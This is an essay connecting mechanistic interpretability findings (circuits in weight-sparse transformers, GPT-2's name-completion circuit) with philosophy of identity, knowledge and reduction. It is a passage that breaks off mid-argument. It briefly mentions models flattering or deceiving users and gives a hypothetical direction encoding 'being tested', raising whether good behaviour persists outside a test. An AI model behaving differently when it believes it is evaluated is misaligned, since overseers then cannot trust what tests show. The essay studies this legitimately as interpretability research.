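# What knowledge of a neural network's behaviour tells us about its mechanisms, and the reverse

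## In what ways can a neural network be described, and what would it mean for knowledge to pass between them?

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of very many simple arithmetic steps. A typical step multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple curve. Training adjusts the weights until the network does well at some task. A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of short pieces (tokens) and returns a probability for each token that might come next. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the company designs the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge, and no human can easily decipher the resulting web of connections.

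People can study a trained network by running it on inputs and recording the outputs, or by examining its internal parts. The second approach is called mechanistic interpretability. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines it as producing explanations that concern the model itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace causes and could turn out to be false. It is far from obvious when a finding of one kind gives knowledge of the other. This matters in practice to safety researchers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), observes that many studies assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, and that hardly anyone has tested this assumption.

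### One small network in several vocabularies

It helps to have a network small enough to describe in detail. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. One task they studied was closing a string, which is a piece of quoted text. A Python string can open with a single or a double quotation mark but must close with the same kind. The researchers gave the model code with an open string and looked at which closing mark it predicted.

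The model can be described by its behaviour, which is to put most of its probability on the matching quotation mark, or by its weights, which are matrices filled mostly with zeros. The weights describe it completely, but a person could read them all without learning that the model can close a string.

Weights stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes on a particular input, so they change with it. The model is a transformer, the architecture behind most current AI assistants. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, the residual stream, and every layer adds its own results to that list. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, while MLP layers (for "multi-layer perceptron") work on each position separately. If $h_0$ is the list at the start, then after layer $\ell$, leaving out some rescaling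 steps, it is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where each term stands for what that layer added. Because the contributions simply add up, researchers can remove or replace one of them and watch what happens to the output.

Two activations matter for closing strings. Channel 985 is positive on an opening quotation mark of either kind, while channel 460 is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one. Gao and colleagues call the first a "quote detector" and the second a "quote type classifier". Both names describe features, which are properties of the input or context that researchers take a network to encode, usually as directions in its activations. Each name is a hypothesis, and inputs outside the task can provide evidence against it. When the team checked its nodes on the whole range of training text, some kept exactly one meaning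 and others did not. In ordinary networks, single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions that run across many neurons.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers take to carry out a particular task. The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The first MLP layer writes two signals, one that detects quote marks and one that indicates their type. An attention head in layer 10 then uses these signals to predict the closing quote. Attention heads compare a "query" at the current position with a "key" at each earlier position, and copy a "value" from the positions where the two match well. Here the query is a positive constant, the quote detector supplies the key, and the quote type supplies the value. So the head finds the opening mark, whichever kind it is, and copies the sign of its type signal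 to the end of the string, where the sign shifts the prediction toward a single or double quote.

Gao and colleagues tested this account by freezing every node outside the circuit at its average activation, and the model could still do the task. When they deleted only the circuit's nodes, performance fell severely. These results support the claim that the circuit describes the mechanism, meaning the organised internal parts and operations that produce the behaviour.

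Other circuits use coarser units. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, picks the right name to end a sentence. The nodes in their circuit are 26 whole attention heads, grouped into 7 classes. Descriptions can also be finer, down to single weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, deleted weights one at a time, had a language model write a short rule describing the contexts where the deletion changed the predictions, and then tested the rule on new text. A rule passed if it accounted for at least three quarters of the weight's effect while applying to no more than half of all positions. About 15% of the non-zero weights in a sparse code model from Gao and colleagues reliably had such a rule, compared with 0.4% in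 Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

### Three things called behaviour

People use the word "behaviour" for different things. A network with weights $\theta$ computes a function $f_\theta$ from a set $X$ of possible inputs to a set of outputs. Barez and colleagues define the behavioural study of a model as the study of pairs $(x, f_\theta(x))$ for inputs $x$ in a finite test set $D$. Those pairs are the tested behaviour, while the full behaviour is the output on every input in $X$.

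The gap between a network's full behaviour and what tests observe is enormous even for toy models. Most of the models that Gao and colleagues trained read at most 256 tokens. With a vocabulary of only a thousand tokens, there would be $10^{768}$ different inputs of that length. Testing cannot cover them all, so any claim about full behaviour rests on an inference from a sample of outputs or from something inside the network.

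People also describe a model's behaviour in terms of purpose, saying that it flatters the user, deceives, or tries to pass a test. Evaluators measure sycophancy and deception in this sense, and these are often the descriptions that matter for safety. But they go beyond a record of outputs. For example, whether the reply "What a wonderful poem" is flattery depends on how good the poem is and on what the model would have written if someone else had been the author. It may also depend on whether one thinks flattery needs an aim, so two people could agree about every output of a model and still disagree about whether it flatters.

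Task names can hide a milder version of the same problem. Wang and colleagues studied a sentence-completion task called "indirect object identification". The model receives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small gets this right about 80% of the time; the run in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) came out at 79.7%. "It identifies the indirect object" describes the task researchers set, not the function GPT-2 small computes, which includes the wrong answers too.

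### Marr's levels

Many researchers sort descriptions of a network into three levels, which the vision scientist David Marr published in their best-known form in 1982. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020), by Hamrick and Mohamed, restates them for machine learning. The computational level concerns a system's goal, inputs and outputs. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures that achieve the goal, and the implementation level concerns how the system exists physically or in software. Marr's example was a cash register, which computes addition. It might add decimal digits and carry, or work in binary, and either procedure could run on metal gears or electronics.

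The string-closing model fits each level only loosely, although at first it seems to fit well enough. It computes the matching quotation mark. Its algorithm detects the opening mark and copies the type forward, and it runs on particular channels and one attention head.

*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), a doctoral thesis, places behavioural tests at Marr's top level, the computational level, because they need no access to a model's internals. This is convenient for comparing models with different architectures. But Marr's computational level includes a goal, and a list of outputs does not contain one. When GPT-2 small gives the wrong name, its outputs fit both the reading that it failed to identify the indirect object and the reading that it succeeded at computing a slightly different function.

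The middle level is also ambiguous, because "the algorithm" can mean either the procedure by which a network learns or the procedure it carries out once trained. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), Hamrick and Mohamed applied the levels to the learning process. For a network that learns to act for reward, they placed the learning algorithm at the algorithmic level and the choice of architecture and optimiser at the implementation level. Later interpretability work applies the levels to the trained network.

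Interpretability researchers usually take the lowest level of description, implementation, to be a network's neurons and connections rather than the computer chips it runs on. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), for example, defines this level as the "neural substrate" of an algorithm. But the weights on those connections are also the nearest thing a network has to a program, and changing them can change the algorithm, so neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges. That paper also reports a more radical doubt, from researchers who use neural networks to model human thought, that many aspects of human behaviour may have no functional explanation. Gao and colleagues raise a similar worry about capable language models, which might perform complex tasks in ways that have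 no simple description. If so, describing a network at the middle level, as an algorithm, would sometimes give people little they could use.

### Two inferences between internals and behaviour

Marr's scheme sorts questions about a network but does not settle when an answer at one level supports an answer at another, a problem that is unusually sharp for networks. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe that in an obvious sense "we already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model". Every output follows from the weights and the arithmetic, and researchers can measure and change each number exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. Yet this knowledge does not bring an understanding of the principles behind what the model does. Geiger and colleagues propose to connect the low-level facts to those principles with causal abstraction,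 a test of whether a simple algorithm and the detailed network respond alike to matched interventions. Gottlob Frege raised a related puzzle earlier in the philosophy of language when he asked how a person can know a thing under one name and still have something to learn about it under another.

Researchers can infer behaviour from internals, or internals from behaviour. Gao and colleagues made the first kind of inference with a second circuit, which decides whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. The circuit measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and then applies a threshold. Because the average shrinks as the text gets longer, the researchers expected the model to close long nested lists with too few brackets. It did, even with all the parts outside the circuit left in place. They also expected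 stray open brackets in an earlier code comment to make the model close a flat list with one bracket too many, and this happened as well. Long lists even caused the same error in ordinary dense models of similar ability.

This is a clean success, but the conclusion was only about which bracket comes next. A conclusion stated in terms of purposes would need a bridge principle, a statement that links terms from one level of description to terms from another, such as "this feature encodes deception". Someone would have to defend that statement too.

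The opposite inference goes from a behavioural finding to a claim about internals. Someone who sees a model close strings correctly might conclude that it keeps track of the opening quotation mark. But a model that copies the most recent quotation mark of any kind would give the same answers unless another mark intervenes, such as the apostrophe in "it's". Barez and colleagues point out more generally that models with identical input–output behaviour may carry out radically different computations.

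Researchers who can intervene on a network have more evidence than its ordinary outputs provide, but they can still conclude too much from it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish information that is merely present in a network from information the network uses, and finding that a part matters from knowing what it does. They illustrate the second distinction with zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one song region of the brain disrupts singing at once, but permanent damage to that region causes only a temporary deficit, because the sudden silencing also disrupts circuits downstream. Similarly, when researchers delete an attention head from a language model, later components can partly compensate for the loss.

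A neural network's weights fix its behaviour. In a language model, the weights and the input together determine the probabilities it returns, so two copies with the same weights and arithmetic cannot differ in full behaviour. But behaviour does not fix the mechanism, at least when the mechanism is described by its weights, because renumbering the neurons in a layer rearranges the matrices without changing any output.

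A person can know facts that determine how a network behaves without knowing how it behaves. Someone may have every weight of the bracket model on a disk and not know that it fails on long lists. They could find out by running it on long lists, if they thought to try that, or by working out its circuit.

Whether the evidence justifies an inference is a separate question, since it can do so even when the known facts don't determine the answer. If a model has correctly closed a thousand varied strings, we have good reason to expect it to close the next similar one correctly, though no guarantee. A guess based on a feature's label, meanwhile, may be true but unjustified. Gao and colleagues vary their wording with the strength of their evidence. They are "confident" about the string-closing mechanism and "reasonably confident" about the bracket-counting one, in both cases only for the inputs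 in the task. For a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string and which they could not fully disentangle, they write only that they "believe" the model works as they describe.

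## How do philosophers treat one fact known under two descriptions?

In 1892 the German logician Gottlob Frege asked how a true identity statement can tell anyone anything new. The ancient Greeks used the name Hesperus for a bright light in the west after sunset, and Phosphorus for a bright light in the east before sunrise. Both lights are the planet Venus. Anyone can accept "Hesperus is Hesperus" without looking at the sky, but people needed astronomical observations to find out that Hesperus is Phosphorus. This is puzzling because both sentences seem to state that one planet is identical with itself.

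The same difference appears in reports of what people know. An early stargazer might learn both names and think they belong to different bodies. One evening she sees Venus in the west, so she knows that Hesperus is visible. But it seems wrong to say she knows that Phosphorus is visible. She would deny that it is, because she thinks Phosphorus appears only in the morning.

But a basic rule of logic appears to allow exactly that addition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege’s Problem* states the rule like this:

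$$t_1 = t_2, \quad \varphi(t_1) \quad \therefore \quad \varphi(t_2)$$

Here $t_1$ and $t_2$ are expressions that refer to things, and $\varphi(t_1)$ is a sentence containing $t_1$. If Istanbul is Constantinople, and Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, then so does Constantinople. But with the sentence "the stargazer knows that Hesperus is visible", the rule leads from two truths to an apparent falsehood. The philosopher W. V. Quine called such positions in a sentence referentially opaque. An opaque context is a sentence frame, such as "she knows that ...", in which swapping coreferential expressions (ones that refer to the same thing) can change a truth into a falsehood. The encyclopedia calls these failures of substitution "apparent" because some philosophers think that nothing false follows.

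The stargazer's ignorance that Hesperus is Phosphorus explains why she would not draw the conclusion herself, but not why the inference fails. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out about a similar case, the rule that lets us swap two names for the same thing has no premise about what she knows. The rule would even let us prove that she does know the identity, since she surely knows that Hesperus is Hesperus, and we can replace the second "Hesperus" with "Phosphorus". Anyone who wants to block the inference has to explain what names contribute to a sentence when they come after "knows that".

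### Frege's answer: two thoughts

Frege distinguished a name's reference, the thing it stands for, from its sense, the way it presents that thing to a thinker. "Hesperus" presents Venus as a body seen in the evening, and "Phosphorus" presents it as a body seen in the morning. Because the senses differ, "Hesperus is visible" and "Phosphorus is visible" express different thoughts, and a stargazer who doesn't know that both names refer to Venus can accept one and reject the other without being irrational.

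Frege also held that after "knows that" or "believes that", a name refers to its ordinary sense instead of the object it usually names. On this view, "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" refer to different things in that position, so the rule of substitution does not apply to them.

Some critics find it hard to believe that a name switches reference inside a belief report, but Frege's followers can do without the switch. Quine noticed that "Giorgione is so-called because of his size" is true, while "Barbarelli is so-called because of his size" is false. Both names refer to the same Italian painter, but swapping them changes what "so" refers to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* suggests that verbs like "believes" might similarly respond to the sense of a name while the name keeps its usual reference.

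Frege's theory has more trouble with words like "I". Suppose Bob Smith says, "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics." Bob's "I" expresses a first-person way of thinking about himself. Alice does not think of him that way, but the report can still be true. Ordinary names raise a similar problem, because people associate different information with the same name, yet we still say that many of them believe the same thing about the person or thing it names. A follower of Frege can reply that the believer's way of thinking only has to be related closely enough to the speaker's, but it is hard to say how close is enough.

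Kripke's *A Puzzle About Belief* (1979) raises a different objection. Many people who have heard of Richard Feynman and Murray Gell-Mann could say only that each is a leading theoretical physicist. If the sense of a name is the description a speaker attaches to it, the two names have the same sense for these people. Yet they can still wonder whether Feynman and Gell-Mann are one physicist or two. The same is true of "Cicero" and "Tully", which do name one Roman. So a person can treat two names differently without attaching different descriptions to them. This counts heavily against the idea that senses are descriptions, but less against the broader idea that one thing can be presented to a person in two ways.

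### One proposition under different guises

Philosophers inspired by Bertrand Russell, including Nathan Salmon and Scott Soames, gave a very different answer. On their view, a name contributes nothing to a proposition except the thing it refers to. A proposition is what a sentence expresses and what a person believes or knows. The proposition that Hesperus is visible contains the planet itself rather than a way of thinking about it. The proposition that Phosphorus is visible contains the same planet and the same property, so it is the same proposition. The stargazer therefore already knows that Phosphorus is visible.

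Salmon explains the stargazer's confusion by saying that a person always grasps a proposition under some guise, a way it appears to her. The stargazer accepts this proposition under its "Hesperus" guise and rejects it under its "Phosphorus" guise. She believes both the proposition and its negation, but on Salmon's view that is irrational only when someone believes both in the same way.

Most of these Russellians hold that "she knows that Phosphorus is visible" is true but sounds false because of what it suggests. If John never drinks, "John is sober today" is true, but it suggests that he is sometimes drunk. Similarly, the sentence about Phosphorus suggests that the stargazer would agree to the words "Phosphorus is visible", which she would not.

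The comparison with John is weaker than it looks. Once we hear the explanation, most of us readily agree that "John is sober today" is true and merely misleading, but few people who know the astronomy react that way to the sentence about the stargazer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point. On the standard theory of such suggestions, by the philosopher H. P. Grice, a hearer must be able to work out the suggestion from what the speaker literally said, but ordinary speakers give no sign of realising that the two reports literally mean the same thing. David Braun, another Russellian, accepts this criticism and looks elsewhere for the source of the mistake.

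On the Russellian view, a true report of someone's beliefs can be a poor guide to her actions unless it comes with information about guises. In the Superman stories, the reporter Lois Lane does not realise that her colleague Clark Kent is Superman. Suppose she needs someone to move heavy boxes and Clark is standing nearby with nothing to do. If we are told that Lois believes that Clark is strong, we expect her to ask him for help, but she doesn't. Russellians still count the report as true. They can accept this result, but they then need guises to explain much of what Frege explained with senses.

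### Letting the context decide

Mark Crimmins and John Perry wanted to keep both the single proposition and the ordinary verdict on the stargazer. In their 1989 theory, a belief report refers to a proposition and, tacitly, to a way of grasping it. When we say that she believes that Phosphorus is visible, we usually mean that she believes it in a "Phosphorus" way, which is false. Mark Richard (1990) argued that the meaning of the verb "believes" depends on context. In his view, a report is true if the sentence after "believes that" acceptably translates one of the person's thoughts, and the conversation determines which translations are acceptable.

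This fits much of how we ordinarily describe what people know. It would be false to say the stargazer knew that Phosphorus was visible if we are asking why she didn't write "Phosphorus" in her notebook, but the same statement might be acceptable if we only want to know whether clouds had hidden the planet from her.

The drawback of Crimmins and Perry's account is that no word in the sentence stands for the way of grasping. Many philosophers of language want everything a sentence says to come from some element of it, partly because it is otherwise hard to separate what the sentence says from what a speaker conveys with it. Richard's account has trouble with confused reporters. Lois may apply one standard when she reports what Superman thinks about the villain Lex Luthor and another when she reports what Clark thinks. Since Superman and Clark are the same man, the two standards can conflict.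 No translation then satisfies both, so some of the obviously true things she says about him come out false.

### Kripke's puzzle about belief

Kripke argued that philosophers in this debate may have misidentified the source of the problem. In his example, Pierre, who speaks only French, hears wonderful things about a city he calls Londres and says, "Londres est jolie" (London is pretty). Later he moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours without translating it into French, and comes to say, "London is not pretty." He doesn't realise that he is living in Londres, and he doesn't take back what he said in French. Kripke asks whether Pierre believes that London is pretty.

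Kripke answers the question with two principles that we use all the time without noticing. According to the principle of disquotation, if a normal speaker thinks about a sentence and sincerely agrees to it, then she believes what it expresses. According to the principle of translation, a correct translation of a true sentence is also true. We can conclude from what Pierre says in French that he believes London is pretty, and from what he says in English that he believes London is not pretty. But Pierre also refuses to agree to the English sentence "London is pretty". If we add that a normal speaker who is not hiding anything will agree to every sentence that expresses something she believes, it follows that he does not believe London is pretty, which contradicts what we concluded from his French.

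This argument does not involve substituting one name for another in a report of belief. Kripke compares the situation to a mathematical proof that refutes a hypothesis in topology using a background assumption about sets that is itself contradictory. Such a proof is no evidence against the hypothesis. Likewise, if ordinary ways of reporting belief produce contradictions without any substitution, the contradictions in the Hesperus case do not show that substitution was at fault.

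The puzzle can also arise without translation, in one language and with one name. Peter hears about a pianist called Paderewski and says he has musical talent. He later hears about a politician called Paderewski, who is in fact the same man. Peter assumes that the politician is someone else and says that he has no musical talent.

A follower of Frege can easily describe Pierre's state of mind as involving two modes of presentation of one city. But we still need to know whether the English sentence "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is true. If "Londres" and "London" have different senses, the usual translation between them is wrong. Salmon, in *A Note on Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, counts the resulting mistranslation of ordinary French belief reports against solutions of this type.

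Salmon holds that Pierre really has contradictory beliefs, but that his circumstances completely excuse him. He argues from definitions. A normal speaker takes a sentence to express the proposition it actually expresses, and someone who sincerely assents to a sentence does so because they believe the proposition they take it to express. So a normal speaker who sincerely assents to a sentence believes the proposition it expresses. Salmon rejects only the converse, that someone who withholds assent lacks the belief. Kripke had rejected the charge of inconsistency, writing of Pierre that "He lacks information, not logical acumen." Salmon's derivation is valid, but it assumes that "Londres est jolie" and "London is pretty" express the same proposition. Salmon calls this assumption trivially true, but a follower of Frege would disagree, so the derivation is unlikely to change anyone's mind.

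Contextual theories explain Pierre's case rather well. They let us say that "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is true when we are talking about the views he formed in France, and false when we are talking about the street he lives in. The speaker knows that Pierre is confused and can adjust for it. But Richard had earlier invented a case in which the speaker herself is confused. Sally is on the telephone to Bill. Through her window she sees a man in a phone booth with a steamroller heading towards him, and she waves at him in alarm. The man is Bill, but neither of them realises it. Bill tells her that a woman is waving at him and believes that he is in danger. Sally trusts him, so she agrees that the woman waving at Bill believes that Bill is in danger. She is that woman, but she would sincerely deny believing that the person on the telephone is in danger. Richard later explained this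 too as a shift of context, but it is less plausible that Sally shifts between two standards when she doesn't know there are two.

Other philosophers drew more radical conclusions. In *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, Lewis (1981) argued that the case refutes a simple analysis of belief sentences. The later *Lewis on What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe* reports that he accepted both "Pierre believes that London is pretty" and "Pierre believes that London is not pretty" as true descriptions of the case. But he denied that Pierre believes either of the propositions that "London is pretty" and "London is not pretty" express. Kripke officially endorsed no solution, but Salmon reads him as leaning towards the view that such belief reports are neither true nor false.

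None of these theories is clearly better than the others. But Kripke also remarks that we can describe all the relevant facts about Pierre without difficulty in one terminology. We can say which sentences he accepts, in which language, and where he learned them. The difficulty arises only when we ask whether he believes that London is pretty and want a yes or no answer. So when it matters what somebody knows, it is safer to state the description under which they know it.

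### De re and de dicto

Some reports of what a person knows deliberately leave out how she thinks of the thing she knows about. Suppose a detective knows that a colleague in her office takes sugar in his tea, but not that he committed the murder she is investigating. We can say that she knows, of the murderer, that he takes sugar in his tea. Philosophers call this a de re report ("about the thing"), because it relates her to a man and leaves open how she thinks of him. It would be false to say that she knows that the murderer takes sugar in his tea. That is a de dicto report ("about what is said"), because the words after "knows" give the content of her knowledge.

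A de re report of what the detective knows is about the man himself, not her idea of him, so we may describe him however we like. This makes such reports convenient but easy to misuse. We can say that she knows a lot about the murderer, but her knowledge won't help her make an arrest if she doesn't know that he is the murderer.

The same distinction applies to necessity. Kripke uses the example "it is necessary that Jones's favourite number is even". Suppose Jones's favourite number is 2. The sentence is false if we read it de dicto, because Jones could have preferred 3, but true if we read it de re, because 2 could not have been odd.

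### Necessary truths that people discover by experience

Descriptions like "Jones's favourite number" pick out different things in different possible situations. In his 1970 lectures *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke argued that a name picks out the same thing in every possible situation, and he called any expression that does this a rigid designator. For example, when we say that Jupiter might never have formed, we are still talking about Jupiter.

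It follows that a true identity between two rigid names is necessary. Everything is necessarily identical with itself, so $\Box(c = c)$, where the box means "it is necessary that". If $c$ and $d$ are rigid names and $c = d$, replacing one $c$ with $d$ gives $\Box(c = d)$. There is no possible situation in which Hesperus is not Phosphorus. Another body might have appeared in the evening sky in place of Venus, but it would not have been Hesperus.

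Kripke extended the argument to scientific identities such as "water is H₂O". Chemists had to discover the composition of water by experiment, and before they did, it was reasonable to believe something else. But if water is H₂O, a clear, drinkable liquid with a different composition would only resemble water.

Before Kripke, many philosophers assumed that people can know every necessary truth a priori, meaning without evidence from experience. His examples show that a person may need such evidence to learn that two names refer to the same thing, even when they could not have referred to different things.

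### What Mary learns

The philosopher Frank Jackson published the best-known argument about knowledge under two descriptions in 1982. In it, Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she learns every physical fact about colour and colour vision from black-and-white books and television. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Surely she learns what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that not all facts are physical, because Mary knew all the physical facts and still had a fact to learn. This is the knowledge argument against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. Jackson later gave up its conclusion.

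One popular reply is that Mary learns an old fact in a new way. In her room she already knew all about the brain state that people are in when they see red. When she sees the tomato, she enters that state herself and gains a new concept of it, which people can usually acquire only by having the experience. With that concept she can think "seeing red is like this". Her thought is new, but she already knew the fact that makes it true under a neuroscientific description. The stargazer is in a similar position when she already knows that Hesperus is visible and then learns that Phosphorus is.

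The reply depends on how finely we divide facts. If a fact is a true thought in Frege's sense, then Mary learns a new fact even if physicalism is true, so Jackson's argument proves nothing about the physical world. The argument threatens physicalism only if it uses a coarser notion of fact, on which facts depend only on things and their properties.

The main objection is that a new way of thinking about a thing normally goes with a new property of the thing. J. J. C. Smart discussed a version of this worry in 1959 and credited it to Max Black. The stargazer has two ways of thinking about Venus because Venus has two properties, appearing in the evening and appearing in the morning. She doesn't know that a single body has both. Mary's new way of thinking about her brain state should likewise go with a property of that state. If the property is physical, she already knew that the brain state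 had it. If it isn't, physicalism is false, which is what Jackson set out to prove.

Defenders of the reply, such as Brian Loar, answer that Mary's new concept refers to the experience directly, without going through any further property. Kripke's example of a person who can refer to Feynman and Gell-Mann without a description that distinguishes them is a partial precedent. But that person lacks ordinary facts and could learn how the two men differ by looking them up, whereas Mary already knows all the physical facts and still seems unable to work out what red looks like.

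Philosophers disagree about whether this makes Mary's case unusual. David Chalmers and Jackson have argued that someone who understood the word "water" and knew everything about the microscopic physics of the world could work out that water is H₂O. If they are right, Mary's case differs from other scientific identities, which counts against the reply. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker deny that anyone could work out even that water is H₂O from physics and an understanding of the words alone. If they are right, Mary's case is less unusual than it seems.

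### The identity must itself be known

For most purposes there is no need to settle these debates. Let $K$ mean "S knows that", where S is some person. Then the premises

$$K(a \text{ is } F), \quad a = b$$

do not entail $K(b \text{ is } F)$, at least if we read the report de dicto and care about what S could say or act on using the name "b". But if S also knows that $a = b$, and concludes from the two things she knows that $b$ is $F$, then she does know that $b$ is $F$.

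The inference now requires S to know the identity. It is not enough that the identity is true, or that the person reporting on S knows it. S also has to put the two pieces of knowledge together, because people do not automatically believe everything that follows from what they know. The inference then relies on closure, the principle that knowledge extends to what one competently deduces from it. Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick both rejected closure as a general principle. In Dretske's best-known example, a zoo visitor knows that the animal in front of him is a zebra but arguably does not know that it isn't a cleverly painted mule. Such doubts give little reason to distrust a simple inference from one name to another.

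For example, suppose a team has made a numbered list of directions in a language model's activations, and direction 4,112 is the model's representation of being tested. An analyst measures the activations on some input and finds that direction 4,112 is active, but she doesn't know what it represents.

The analyst knows that direction 4,112 is active, but she does not know that this direction is the model's representation of being tested. We can still say that she knows, of the model's representation of being tested, that it is active, because a de re report lets us describe the direction in any way we please. But she does not know that the model's representation of being tested is active, so she could not say whether the model was treating the input as a test. She also has no reason to wonder whether the model's good behaviour on this input would continue outside the test, just as Lois has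 no reason to ask Clark about the boxes.

Frege and Salmon would agree about this case, because "the model's representation of being tested" is a description, not a name, and Russellians accept that swapping descriptions can change a proposition. The two would disagree if another team had studied the same direction and named it "T". Salmon would say that the analyst already knows that T is active, and even that direction 4,112 is T, though not under a guise that would lead her to agree to those words. In practice, then, a Russellian should require the analyst to know the identity under the two guises she wants to connect. On either theory, we should not expect her to recognise direction 4,112 in the other team's results.

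Now suppose a colleague establishes that direction 4,112 is the model's representation of being tested, and tells the analyst. From this and her measurement, the analyst can conclude that the model's representation of being tested is active. She now knows this, and her knowledge rests on two pieces of evidence, one for the measurement and one for the identity.

It would be different if she had merely read the words "being tested" next to number 4,112 in a list of automatically generated labels that are often wrong. Even if this label were right, she would have made a lucky guess. If she is 99% sure that direction 4,112 is active but only 70% sure that it is the model's representation of being tested, she can be at most 70% sure that both are true. Perfect measurements of the direction would not raise that limit, because they are evidence about whether it is active and not about what it represents.

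The identity in this example also differs from "Hesperus is Phosphorus" in being contingent. Had training gone a little differently, the model might have represented being tested along another direction, along several, or not at all. Finding that the identity holds in one model therefore does not establish that it holds in the next. The direction may even realise the property of representing a test rather than be identical to it, meaning that it is the lower-level arrangement that gives this particular model the property.

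## Are a finding about internals and a finding about behaviour two descriptions of the same fact?

Gao and colleagues studied a model that closes strings in code. On one piece of code, channel 460 is positive at the opening quotation mark, and the model predicts a double quotation mark at the end of the string. These findings seem to be two separate facts. By contrast, "Hesperus is visible" and "Phosphorus is visible" describe the same fact, because both names refer to Venus.

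The two findings are different facts, because one can hold without the other. That would be impossible if they were the same fact, just as Hesperus cannot be visible while Phosphorus is hidden, since both are the same planet. Suppose someone deletes the attention head in layer 10 and runs the model on the same code again. Channel 460 will still be positive at the opening mark, because the first MLP layer writes that signal long before layer 10. But the model will have lost the signal that tips its prediction toward a double mark.

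The same is true of the network as a whole. Which weights it has and which function it computes are different facts, because renumbering the neurons changes the weights but not the function. Both facts are about the same network, just as "Venus is hot" and "Venus is bright" are about the same planet.

### Identity, realisation, parts and causes

Some pairs of descriptions are like "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", two names for Venus. "Channel 460" and "the quote type classifier" pick out the same thing if the longer phrase is only a nickname for the channel. Anyone who knows they are the same can restate any finding about one as a finding about the other.

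*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" both for a component inside a model, such as a direction in its activations, and for a property of the input, such as being about the Golden Gate Bridge. Sharing a word makes it easy to treat the two as identical when they are not. Philosophers call the component a vehicle and the property its content. "This direction is the Golden Gate Bridge feature" may only name the vehicle, or it may make a claim about what the vehicle represents. Such a claim needs evidence about which inputs activate the direction and how the network uses it.

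A different relation, realisation, holds between channel 460 and the higher-level property of keeping track of which kind of string is open. Models with quite different internals could have this property. In this model, given the rest of the wiring, a positive value in channel 460 at the opening quotation mark amounts to keeping track of a double-quoted string. Someone who knows this can infer the higher-level property from the channel. If we know only that a model keeps track of the open string, we can infer that something inside it realises that property, but we can't tell which part of the model does so or how.

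The attention head in layer 10 is part of the circuit that closes strings, but it does not close strings itself. It only copies a signal from one position to another. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) describes image classifiers similarly. Small filters slide across the picture and respond to edges and curves, later layers combine these into more complex shapes, and a final step turns the resulting scores into a probability for each class, so no single filter classifies the picture. We therefore cannot apply a description of the whole to a part, or the reverse, without knowing how the parts fit together.

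Finally, an internal state can cause an output. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, discuss CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. Researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as a phone. They also found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name. If these neurons help cause the classification, we can explain the mistake and expect similar ones with other labels. But the causal claim supports these predictions only if the rest of the network behaves as usual, because a stronger signal from elsewhere could outweigh the label.

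### Reduction by bridge laws

Philosophers of science have asked a similar question about whole theories, such as whether the theory of heat describes the same facts as the theory of moving molecules. In 1961, Ernest Nagel gave the classic account of how one theory reduces to another. *Intertheory Relations in Physics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes his two formal conditions. Connectability requires assumptions that link every term found only in the reduced theory to terms of the reducing theory. Derivability requires that the laws of the reduced theory follow logically from the reducing theory and those assumptions.

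Gases are the standard example. For an idealised gas of $N$ molecules with average kinetic energy $E$, mechanics gives a relation between pressure $p$ and volume $V$:

$$pV = \tfrac{2}{3} N E$$

Temperature does not appear here, so no law about temperature can follow. But if we add a bridge law, the assumption that $kT = \tfrac{2}{3}E$, where $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is a constant, we get $pV = NkT$, the ordinary gas law.

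Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, put the general pattern into symbols. To reduce a higher-level law $S_1x \to S_2x$, we need three further laws:

$$S_1x \leftrightarrow P_1x, \qquad S_2x \leftrightarrow P_2x, \qquad P_1x \to P_2x$$

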